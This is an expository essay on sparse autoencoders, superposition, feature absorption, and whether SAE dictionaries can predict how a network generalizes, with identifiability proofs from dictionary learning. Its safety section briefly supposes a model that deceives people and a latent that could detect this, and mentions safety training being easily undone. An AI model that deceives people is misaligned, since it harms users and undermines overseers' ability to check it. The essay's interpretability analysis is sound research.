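# Sparse Autoencoders and Generalization: The Missing Mathematical Theory

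## What a sparse autoencoder does, and three meanings of "generalization"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal signals of a larger one. Each layer of a large language model turns its input into a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. The SAE rewrites this list as a sum of a few parts, chosen from thousands or millions, and people can often tell what a part represents. For example, one part is active only on apostrophes, and another is active on most words that begin with S. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs.

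Critics of the method mostly accept that the parts are often readable. They object that no mathematical theory connects the parts to the training that produced the network, or to the network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data. Judging this objection requires care because "generalization" has at least three meanings in this literature.

### Activations, features and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. The main activation vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, one of the small open models on which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) tested the method. Interpretability researchers first studied single neurons, which are individual coordinates of such vectors, and found that many respond to several unrelated things.

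A feature is a unit that the network represents or uses, such as "this word starts with S". According to the linear representation hypothesis, features are directions in activation space and combine by addition. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and strength $a_i$, the activation is $a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + \dots$. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, so the features may be complicated functions of the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong version, in which all of them are, and reports evidence against the strong version in some models.

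"Feature" has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property a person can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They wrote with the last one in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A plane is enough to show how. It has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a network with two numbers and three features must either drop a feature or let the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues note that for three equally important and equally sparse features the best overlapping arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

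$$w_1=(1,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, so the activation is $(1,0)$. We read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which gives $1$ for feature 1 and $-\tfrac12$ for each of the others. Those two false readings are called interference, and a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) removes them. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so the ReLU leaves the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present equally, their vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and they seldom occur together.

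Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features and describes a middle regime in which directions already overlap but some features are still not stored. Real layers can fit far more features than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of the toy networks' behaviour carries over to real ones.

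The triangle also shows why it is hard to recover the feature strengths from an activation. Because $w_1+w_2+w_3=0$, the activation $(1,0)$ could come from feature 1 alone at strength 1, from feature 1 at strength 2 with features 2 and 3 at strength 1 each, or from infinitely many other mixtures. An SAE assumes that the right mixture is the one with the fewest active features. In practice the directions are also unknown, so the SAE has to find them along with the strengths.

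The task of finding directions whose sparse sums make up the data is older than language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced the unsupervised learning of sparse representations in 1996, according to *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Elhage and colleagues trace their assumption of sparse features to Olshausen's work on vision and the statistics of natural images, and their toy models of September 2022 gave interpretability researchers a reason to borrow the technique. Conjecture's interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, then tested it on artificial activations whose true features were known in advance. Cunningham and colleagues built on that report and published a full study of SAEs on language models in September 2023. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published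 *Towards Monosemanticity*, a full study of SAEs on a one-layer transformer. By June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, as reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and computes $M$ numbers from it, where $M$ is usually much larger than $d$. The decoder turns those numbers back into an approximate copy of $x$:

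$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function, such as ReLU, that sets many of the $M$ numbers to zero. Each of the $M$ units is called a latent. Latent $i$ has a strength $f_i(x)$ on each input and a fixed direction $d_i$ in activation space. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", but the two words need separate meanings because a latent is a product of the method and may not match anything the network uses.

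Training adjusts the weights of the SAE to make the following loss small, on average over a large stock of activations:

$$\mathcal L(x)=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The vector $x-\hat x$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, and the first term is its squared length. $S$ penalizes codes with many active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with no such penalty could rebuild its input without separating anything in it.

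Researchers enforce sparsity in several ways:

- The L1 variant penalises the sum of the latents' strengths, which pushes weak latents to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each input, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold of its own, below which the latent counts as zero, and penalises the number of active latents.

The L1 penalty, unlike the other two, makes latents too weak. If a single latent's correct strength is $a$, minimising $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$ gives $f=a-\lambda/2$. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that the L1 penalty can also be reduced without making the latents any sparser. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. SAEs with an L1 penalty therefore usually hold each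 direction $d_i$ at length 1.

Two effects seen in trained dictionaries, feature splitting and feature absorption, come up repeatedly in the debate. Feature splitting occurs when a feature that has one latent in a small dictionary is spread over several narrower latents in a larger one, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general property fails to fire in some cases where it should, because a more specific latent represents the general direction in those cases instead.

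Absorption follows fairly directly from the loss. Suppose that "short" never occurs without "starts with S", and that the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate latents, each at strength 1, give an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent along the diagonal between them reconstructs the same activation at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features with perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair, and the SAE still recovered the other two features. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

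### What enters the loss and what does not

The only data in the formula are activations. In the usual setup, which *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, researchers run a large corpus through the network, collect the activations at one fixed layer, and train the SAE on them while keeping the network frozen.

The SAE's loss does not include the network's weights, which affect it only through the activations they produce. If two networks with different weights gave identical activations at that layer on that corpus, an SAE would have the same problem to solve for both, even if their later layers did different things. The loss also leaves out the history of the network's training, because the activations come from one finished snapshot. It leaves out the network's own loss on old or new inputs too, so it does not measure whether the network's predictions were right.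 Sharkey and colleagues make the related point that an SAE decomposes the activations that go into and out of a network's mechanisms but does not describe the mechanisms themselves. Transcoders, which predict the activations of the next layer, and crosscoders, which can reconstruct those of many layers at once, are also fitted to activations.

A low loss therefore doesn't show by itself that an SAE has found structure in the data. Gao and colleagues give an extreme case. An SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could assign a latent to every point in the space and reconstruct everything perfectly without finding any structure. Some theorems do establish when a small loss means the SAE has recovered the true directions, under assumptions about the data. In general, though, the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and recovery of a specified structure is a separate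 outcome, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

After training, researchers can check how the reconstruction affects the network by substituting it for the real activation and running the remaining layers. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their SAE of 16 million latents, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Another common measure compares the damage with that from setting the whole layer to zero, and the same SAE scores 98.2% on it. This score sounds much better mostly because zeroing a layer is so destructive.

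### Three questions under one word

Network generalization is how well the interpreted network performs on inputs it did not train on. Its textbook measure is the generalization gap. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the training inputs $z_1,\dots,z_n$ came, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $\ell(\theta,z)$ its loss on input $z$. Then

$$\text{gap}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,z_i),$$

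the expected loss on fresh inputs from $D$ minus the average loss on the training inputs. A network that has merely memorised its training set has a large gap. A shifted distribution is a distribution of inputs that differs from $D$: legal contracts, say, for a model that trained on news. A small gap leaves the network's loss on a shifted distribution open. No SAE figures in any of this, and from that absence critics argue that the SAE loss leaves network generalization undetermined.

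Mechanistic interpretability researchers can't easily dismiss this point as outside their field, because Sharkey and colleagues define the field as the study of the mechanisms that underlie neural network generalization. They say a researcher has understanding when they can use such mechanisms to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs.

Dictionary generalization is how well an SAE trained on one set of activations rebuilds activations from other inputs, and whether the latents it uses fit those inputs. It can occur without network generalization, and network generalization can occur without it. A classifier that has memorised random labels still produces activations on new images, and a dictionary might rebuild those well even though the classifier's answers are no better than guesses. A network can also handle an input for which the dictionary has no suitable latent. Sharkey and colleagues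 cite work in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for the refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. They regard this dependence on the data as undesirable in a method that people once hoped would find a network's fundamental units.

A finding about a latent can also generalize, meaning that it holds beyond the data used to establish it. The finding is usually a label. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read texts on which a latent fired and write a label for it. A language model then used the label to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other texts, and they scored the label by the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, the label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a label about the letter W scored 0.55.

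Such a test can overrate a label that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored high because the scoring barely penalized explanations for covering cases where the unit did not fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore rank a label that rests on selected examples as weak evidence. They rate it higher if it predicts both when the unit fires and when it doesn't on unseen examples, and higher still if it also holds up on near misses chosen to make it fail.

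The three questions can have different answers for the same word, as an example from Chanin and colleagues' experiments shows. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they found a latent that looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. It did not fire on "short". The dictionary still supplied the "starts with S" direction, through a latent for the word "short" that carried a small component of it and fired about five times as strongly as the S latent would have. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the network's choice of first letter. The S latent's label was wrong about "short", but checking the network's accuracy would not have revealed the error, because the network could spell the word without trouble.

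## The case that features lack a theory of generalization

Researchers in the field have made some of the clearest statements of this criticism. Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, say that "current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations". Because "feature" still has no satisfying formal definition, it is hard to say whether networks really store features in superposition or whether superposition is just a convenient way to describe them. If it is only a convenient description, another method may divide networks into more natural parts.

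Sharkey and colleagues suggest looking for better foundations in theories of why neural networks generalize, and they name several candidates. Spline theory describes a network as a function made of many simple pieces, and work on simplicity bias studies why training tends to find simple functions. The neural tangent kernel approximates the training of very wide networks with a much simpler model. Singular learning theory relates what a network learns to the geometry of its loss. They judge that these theories either haven't produced mathematical objects that interpretability researchers can easily use or haven't been successfully connected to interpretability methods. They add that the field can make progress without foundations, because even confused concepts can be useful.

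That passage barely changed between the January 2025 preprint and the version published in September 2025, and the position in 2026 looks similar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, notes that no general theorem yet shows that recovered features are the unique and complete set of a model's internal concepts. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) does claim a link between sparse features and statistical guarantees on generalization, so critics can defensibly say that there is no accepted theory of the connection, but not that there is no theory at all.

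### From data to structure to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that patterns in the training data shape the algorithms and representations that develop inside a network, and that this internal structure determines how the network behaves on new inputs. Predicting that behaviour therefore requires understanding both links.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work on how networks learn to support the first link. Simplified networks without nonlinearities learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Small language models learn which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later how to match nested parentheses. The second link, between internal structure and generalization, is close to true by definition, because a finished network's weights determine its output on every input. It's less obvious that a description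 much shorter than the weights, such as an algorithm a person could follow, would predict those outputs well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that this link "remains to be mathematically clarified".

They argue against relying on tests alone because of underspecification, which means that the training data don't single out one solution. Many settings of the weights can reach the same low loss, and some of them solve the task in qualitatively different ways. Suppose we train an image classifier to detect cows, and every training photo shows either both a cow and grass or neither. One classifier might respond to the shape of the cow and another to the grass. They would disagree about a cow on a beach, but both would be perfect on the training photos and on any test photos from the same source, so such a test couldn't tell them apart.

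So Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that we have to study what is inside the network. They cite SAE results as evidence against the view that networks are too complicated to understand, but they ask for a mathematical foundation, in Bayesian statistics or elsewhere, that would tie such tools to a theory of generalization.

### Features of the activations and features of the network

An SAE could help with the cow classifier if its latents matched the parts that the network uses. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, who also worked on the review by Sharkey and colleagues, give reasons to doubt that they will. They argue that researchers want features of the model, which make the network's own computation as simple as possible to describe, but SAEs are trained to find features of the activations, which describe the statistics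 of a layer as briefly as possible.

In one of their examples, a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could use one for each combination, so that only one is active per object, or use them for blue, red, square and circle, so that two are active. The first arrangement is sparser, so the SAE learns "blue square" even though the network uses "blue" and "square".

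Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. Suppose there are two groups of nine features, with three active in each group at a time. If each feature has its own latent, 6 of 18 latents are active, while if each pair of features from different groups has its own latent, 9 of 81 are active. An SAE would therefore keep the features separate. But that wouldn't show that the network uses them separately, because the network may not compute with the sparsest description of its activations.

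In another example, a layer of ten neurons approximates the function $x^2$. Later layers use only the direction in this ten-dimensional space that gives the value of $x^2$. The activations also vary in other directions because it takes several neurons to build the curve. The activations alone don't show which direction matters, since that depends on the next layer's weights. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reply defending the post agrees that this is not a knockdown argument. The examples show how SAEs can go wrong, but not how often this happens in real models.

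In a thought experiment from the forum debate about SAEs, a network draws whichever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers process the request and summarise it as fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use those numbers to draw. An SAE trained on the later layers, with requests for many animals, might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". But the drawing layers contain no concept of a giraffe. If we set the fifty numbers to suitable values, the network draws a unicorn, even if it has never seen one. A researcher who knew about furriness and tail length could predict this generalization, but a researcher with only a list of animals probably couldn't.

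Nobody ran this as an experiment, and there is a good reply to it. The drawing network does the same thing on every input, while a language model does a huge number of different things, but only a few at once. A dictionary of limited size has to cover them all. It may not have room for a separate latent for each of a thousand animals, so fifty shared latents could be a better use of the space. SAEs could then separate the tasks correctly and still describe each one in terms of the variables the network uses. Whether they do depends on the dictionary's size and the data, and isn't determined by the SAE's loss.

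Lewis Smith, who worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised a broader doubt in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction stands for one concept that people can understand. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Smith thinks there is considerable evidence for the weaker claim that many concepts are directions, but he doubts that everything a network can do corresponds to a feature. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose a move because a deep search through future positions favoured it, and the reasons for the choice may not be represented anywhere in the system.

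Smith also points out that appealing to a feature can postpone an explanation. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't explain how it does so. The latent might respond only to the letters, or it might also depend on grammar, and examples in ordinary Arabic could support the same label in both cases. But the two latents could generalize differently. Persian uses a version of the Arabic script, so a latent that responds only to letters would probably fire on Persian text too, while one that depends on Arabic grammar might not.

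### Two networks with one dictionary

None of these examples rules out the possibility that a better SAE would find the right features. The underdetermination argument is stronger because it applies even to a perfect dictionary.

Let $h$ be the layers of a network up to the one where we train the SAE, so that $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, and let $g$ be the later layers. Suppose two networks, A and B, have the same $h$ but different later layers, $g_A$ and $g_B$.

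1. On every input from the training distribution, $g_A(h(x))=g_B(h(x))$. On some inputs outside it, the two outputs differ.
2. A and B give the SAE the same activations $h(x)$ to train on, so with the same settings and random seed we get the same dictionary for both.
3. Any rule that predicts a network's behaviour on new inputs from the dictionary alone must make the same prediction for A and B.
4. A and B behave differently on some of those inputs, so the rule is wrong about at least one of them.

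In the cow example, suppose the shared layers represent "cow" as a direction $u$ and "grass" as a direction $v$. The later layers of A respond to $u$, and those of B respond to $v$. A dictionary that contains exactly $u$ and $v$ is correct for both networks, but we can't tell from it which one will recognise a cow on a beach. Training the SAE on beach photos wouldn't help, because the shared layers produce the same activations in both networks on those photos.

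With a small change, the argument also covers the generalization gap. Suppose A and B agree only on the training inputs, because B's later layers have memorised the right answers to those inputs and output random answers to all others. A then has a small gap and B has a large one, but their dictionaries are still identical.

This proof shows that such pairs can exist, but not how common they are. Training usually adjusts early and late layers together, so a network that relies on grass might never develop a clear direction for cows. The dictionary would then contain a clue about how the network generalizes. But engineers often adapt a model by freezing its early layers and retraining the later ones, and every version they make this way has the same activations at the frozen layers.

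### When the dictionary merges two features

So far the dictionary has contained the right directions, but an SAE can also miss them. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors that the network learned from varied photos. We train the SAE only on photos that contain both a cow and grass, each at strength 1, or neither. In every training photo with a cow, the activation is $u+v$.

A single merged latent can rebuild this activation exactly:

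$$m=\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2},\qquad u+v=\sqrt2\,m .$$

As in feature absorption, the L1 penalty favours the merger: one latent costs $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, while two separate latents would cost 2.

Now the network sees a cow on a beach, and the activation is $u$ alone. The best reconstruction that the merged latent can give has strength $u\cdot m=1/\sqrt2$:

$$\hat x=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,m=\frac{u+v}{2},\qquad \|u-\hat x\|^2=\left\|\frac{u-v}{2}\right\|^2=\frac12 .$$

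The reconstruction loses half of the activation's squared length and includes grass at half strength, although there is no grass in the photo. With the real activation, network A gets a cow signal of 1 from its direction $u$, and network B gets a signal of 0 from $v$. With the reconstruction, both get ½, so the SAE has removed the difference between the networks on the kind of input where they disagree.

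The example depends on cows and grass always having the same strength. If their strengths varied independently, one latent could no longer reconstruct every activation, and training would favor keeping two. We could also discover the problem by measuring the reconstruction error on beach photos, but someone would have to think of collecting them, and the merged dictionary looks perfect on the original photos.

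### Reading latents together with the later layers

A defender of SAEs can reply that nobody has to interpret a dictionary in isolation. Researchers can also look at how later layers use the latents, and trace circuits, which are chains of components that carry out a particular computation. This does answer part of the underdetermination argument. Suppose the later layers of each network take the dot product of the activation with a direction $r$, where $r=u$ for A and $r=v$ for B. If the reconstruction is good, and we leave out the constant term, the result is

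$$r\cdot\hat x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,(r\cdot d_i).$$

If cow and grass have separate latents, the weights $r\cdot d_i$ on them are 1 and 0 for A, and 0 and 1 for B, so we can see that A uses the cow and B uses the grass.

Reading the weights doesn't help with the merged latent. Both $u\cdot m$ and $v\cdot m$ equal $1/\sqrt2$, so the latent appears to drive the output equally strongly in both networks. Reading the weights helps only if the dictionary has already separated the features that have different weights.

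Other methods use the later layers during training. If the cow classifier has only one layer after $h$, that layer has the same inputs and outputs in A and B on the original photos. A transcoder trained to predict the layer's output on those photos would therefore still be the same for both networks.

End-to-end training does better here. It adjusts the SAE so that the network's output stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For A, a latent in direction $u$ at strength 1 preserves the output with a penalty of 1, compared with 1.41 for the merged latent. For B, the latent that preserves the output with the lowest penalty has direction $v$. The method distinguishes the networks because it feeds their later layers reconstructions such as $u$ alone, which the original photos never produce. But on those photos, the encoder can activate the cow latent equally well from $u$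 or from $v$, so the training data don't determine whether the latent will fire on the beach.

Chughtai and Bushnaq include transcoders and end-to-end SAEs among the possible remedies, but they doubt that the plain version of any public technique handles all of their counterexamples. They also suggest decomposing the weights directly, since the weights contain everything the network computes. The published version of the review by Sharkey and colleagues recommends exploring this too. Decomposing the weights would immediately distinguish A from B, but we would still need data to find out that $u$ means "cow". As a commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* objected, we can't tell from a classifier's weights whether it is safe unless we know what it is classifying.

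The reply therefore repairs much of the argument about a finished network, at least when the dictionary has the right latents and the reconstruction error is harmless. It doesn't explain why training produced A rather than B, or which of them the next training run will produce. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a theory for this part of the problem.

### Why the gap matters for safety

People who make safety claims about a model usually want them to hold on inputs that nobody has tested. Developers try to make models safe mostly by changing the training data, for example by adding good answers or human ratings of the model's answers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe this as an indirect way to program a model, because developers choose the data but not the internal structure that results. A model could learn a shortcut that matches the intended behaviour on nearly all the training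 data, just as the grass detector does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite research in which safety training was easy to undo, which suggests to them that it made only shallow changes.

They consider the objection that trial and error has been enough so far and will continue to be, and answer it by comparing AI to steam engines, which engineers first developed by tinkering. Accidents increased as the engines ran at higher pressures and temperatures, and thermodynamics became necessary for safety. The comparison gives some reason to expect that more powerful AI will need a theory too. But an analogy can't show when trial and error will stop being enough, or whether a theory of features is the theory we'll need.

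The gap is most serious for the plan Smith calls "enumerative safety", in which researchers list all of a model's features and check whether each one is safe. The list would have to be complete and its labels stay correct on new inputs. Even then, A and B would have identical lists at the layer they share, so the researchers would also need to know what the later layers do with the features.

Looking for particular problems is much less demanding. If researchers find a latent that seems to represent deception, and removing it stops the model from deceiving people on certain inputs, they have learned something about those inputs without any general theory. Smith accepts this use of SAEs but doubts that they can provide exhaustive guarantees. Finding no such latent supports a much weaker conclusion, because the dictionary may have merged it with something else, or the behaviour may not depend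 on a single direction.

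## What dictionary-learning theory proves about sparse autoencoders

We would worry less about merged latents if we could prove when training avoids them. Dictionary learning is the general problem of finding directions whose sparse sums make up a data set, and its theory contains proofs of this kind, some of them more than ten years older than SAEs for language models. They concern identifiability, which means that the data and the objective determine a single dictionary, apart from harmless changes such as reordering its directions. One view is that these proofs already give SAEs the beginnings of a foundation, and that the remaining work is to extend them to the autoencoders people actually train.

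### When only one dictionary fits the data

Suppose that each activation is a sparse sum $x=Wa$, where the $m$ columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $a$ lists their strengths, at most $k$ of which are nonzero. Someone who sees only the activations might instead write them as $x=Vb$, where $V$ also has $m$ columns and $b$ is also sparse. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which $V$ must equal $W$ up to the order and scaling of the columns.

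Their first assumption, the spark condition, is that no two sparse codes produce the same activation:

$$Wa=Wa'\ \text{ with } a,a' \text{ both } k\text{-sparse}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a=a'.$$

Three directions in a plane, arranged as an equilateral triangle, meet this condition for $k=1$, since no two of them are parallel. They fail it for $k=2$, because $w_1=-w_2-w_3$ and Hillar and Sommer allow negative strengths. The second assumption is variety. For every possible set of $k$ features, the sample must contain at least $k+1$ activations in which those features are active at random strengths. Then, with probability one, any $V$ and $b$ that reproduce the whole sample with $k$-sparse codes satisfy

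$$W=VPD,\qquad b=PDa,$$

where $P$ only reorders the directions and $D$ only rescales them.

The proof is short for $k=1$. Each feature appears alone in some activation, so each column of $W$ must be a multiple of some column of $V$. Two features can't share a column of $V$, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. So the $m$ features pair off with the $m$ columns of $V$. For $k=2$, the activations that contain features 1 and 2 fill one plane, and those that contain features 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1. The general proof needs a combinatorial lemma to show that an alternative dictionary must preserve all of these intersections.

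Under the theorem, any method that reproduces the data exactly with sparse enough codes has found the right dictionary. This strong guarantee doesn't cover an SAE trained on a language model, because the SAE leaves a reconstruction error and nobody knows $m$, the number of latents it would need. The cow photos also violate the variety assumption, because none of them shows a cow without grass.

The theorem also requires far more samples than anyone could collect. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, there are about $3\times10^{96}$ possible sets, and the theorem requires 41 activations from each. Hillar and Sommer present these numbers as sufficient, with room for improvement, and other assumptions reduce them enormously. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved that on the order of $n\log n$ random samples are enough for a square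 dictionary, which has as many directions as dimensions and so leaves no room for superposition. For $n=768$ that is about 5,000 samples, if we take the unstated constant to be 1. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm. According to *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018), the guarantee for a sample of this size requires that the number of active features grow no faster than the square root of the dictionary's size.

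Real activations are also noisy. In 2015, Rémi Gribonval, Rodolphe Jenatton and Francis Bach allowed for noise and outliers, and so reached a weaker conclusion, that the L1 objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary. A local minimum is a point that no small change improves, and training could still end up in a different one.

### Why a simple encoder misreads dense features

Even if only one dictionary fits, an SAE still has to compute each feature's strength with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Cui, Zhang and colleagues asked when this is enough in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In their model, each feature is active independently with probability $1-S$, and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The SAE has no bias or L1 penalty, and it uses the same directions to encode and decode.

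As $S$ approaches 1, almost every nonzero activation contains a single feature. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the true feature directions minimize the loss and the SAE reads every feature's strength correctly. They argue that for denser features arranged in pairs or polygons, the true directions are still optimal but the readings are wrong. In one of their examples, three features arranged in a triangle have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and interference reduces the readings to 0.3, 0 and 0 even though the dictionary is correct.

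This mistake adds little to the loss. Let $e$ be the difference between the true strengths and the readings, here $(0.4,\,0.5,\,0.3)$. The SAE's loss is $\|We\|^2=0.03$, the squared length of $e$ after $W$ maps it to two dimensions. The squared error in the strengths themselves is $\|e\|^2=0.50$. Cui and colleagues write the gap between the two as $e^\top(W^\top W-I)\,e$, which is zero if the directions are perpendicular or the readings are right.

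Their remedy is to weight the coordinates of the activation so that those in which many features overlap count for less in the loss. Since $W$ is unknown, they use variance as a rough guide to the weights. This helped in their experiments on artificial data when features were dense. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, it raised the score for how well a written label predicts a latent's activity by 3.8 percentage points on average over twelve layers. Weighting can't fix the problem completely, because if all three readings in the triangle are wrong by the same amount, $We$ is exactly zero and no weighting can reveal the mistake.

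There is a further problem with leaving out the L1 penalty, and it affects the positive half of the result. Take four features in a plane with directions $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which satisfy the assumption about dot products. Now rotate the whole set by 45° to get latents along $r_1$, $-r_1$, $r_2$ and $-r_2$. Because $\text{ReLU}(t)-\text{ReLU}(-t)=t$, the rotated SAE outputs

$$(r_1\cdot x)\,r_1+(r_2\cdot x)\,r_2=x$$

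for every activation. Its loss is zero at any level of sparsity, and none of its latents points along a feature. Cui and colleagues state that the true dictionary is the unique optimum when there are as many latents as features and $S$ approaches 1. For a plain ReLU SAE that can't be right in this case without some further condition. An L1 penalty would supply one, since a lone feature at strength 1 costs 1 with the true dictionary and $\sqrt2$ with the rotated one.

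The assumption about dot products is also restrictive. Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that it allows at most twice as many features as dimensions. Cui and colleagues' artificial data had 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40, so the theorem doesn't cover their experiment. The results still fit the theorem's message, since each latent responded to fewer features as sparsity increased. The theorem also represents the network only as a fixed matrix $W$ applied to independent features, leaving out the training that produced $W$ and any later layers that use the result.

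### Zero loss without the right features

The rotated dictionary is one case of a more general result. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders as one problem, in which an encoder reads one set of activations, a decoder predicts another, and both sets are linear combinations of the same sparse features. If the features are sparse enough, the loss is close to a sum with one term for each feature appearing alone. That sum is zero exactly when the model predicts correctly in every one of these cases. With more latents than features, many different encoders and decoders bring the sum to zero, and some of them contain no true feature. The paper also shows a trained model with near-zero loss and rotated directions.

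They also study how training can get stuck. As long as each latent keeps responding to the same features, the approximate loss is biconvex, meaning that it is bowl-shaped in the decoder when the encoder is fixed and in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, but not necessarily in both together. Their smallest example has two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and two latents, of which only the strongest may fire. The first latent fires on both features and outputs their average, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while the second never fires. Changing only the decoder doesn't help because the average is already the best single output for both features, and changing only the encoder doesn't help because the second latent would output nothing even if it fired. The total loss stays at 1, although a perfect solution exists.

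Tang and colleagues prove that such points, called partial minima, exist for every assignment of features to latents that an encoder can produce and that gives some latent more than one feature. They describe these as places where training can become trapped. That's plausible, but a partial minimum isn't always a trap, since changing the encoder and decoder together may still lower the loss. In their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting dead latents, which never fire, during training gave a lower final loss than leaving them alone. This is consistent with the idea, but their own theorem makes clear that a lower loss doesn't show that the SAE recovered more features.

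The same framework helps explain feature absorption. If one latent can respond to all breeds of dog, an encoder can also give one breed, such as border collies, its own latent and have the "dog" latent respond only to the others. This explains why training can settle on absorption, while the L1 arithmetic with "short" and "starts with S" explains why absorption lowers the loss.

The approximation is off by at most $n^2C(1-S)^2$, where $n$ is the number of features and $C$ is the largest possible loss on any input. This bound is useful only when $n(1-S)$, roughly the number of features active at once, is well below 1. Tang and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 artificial features, each active 1% of the time, in 768 dimensions, so about ten are active at once. The bound is then $100\,C$, which is useless because the loss can't exceed $C$.

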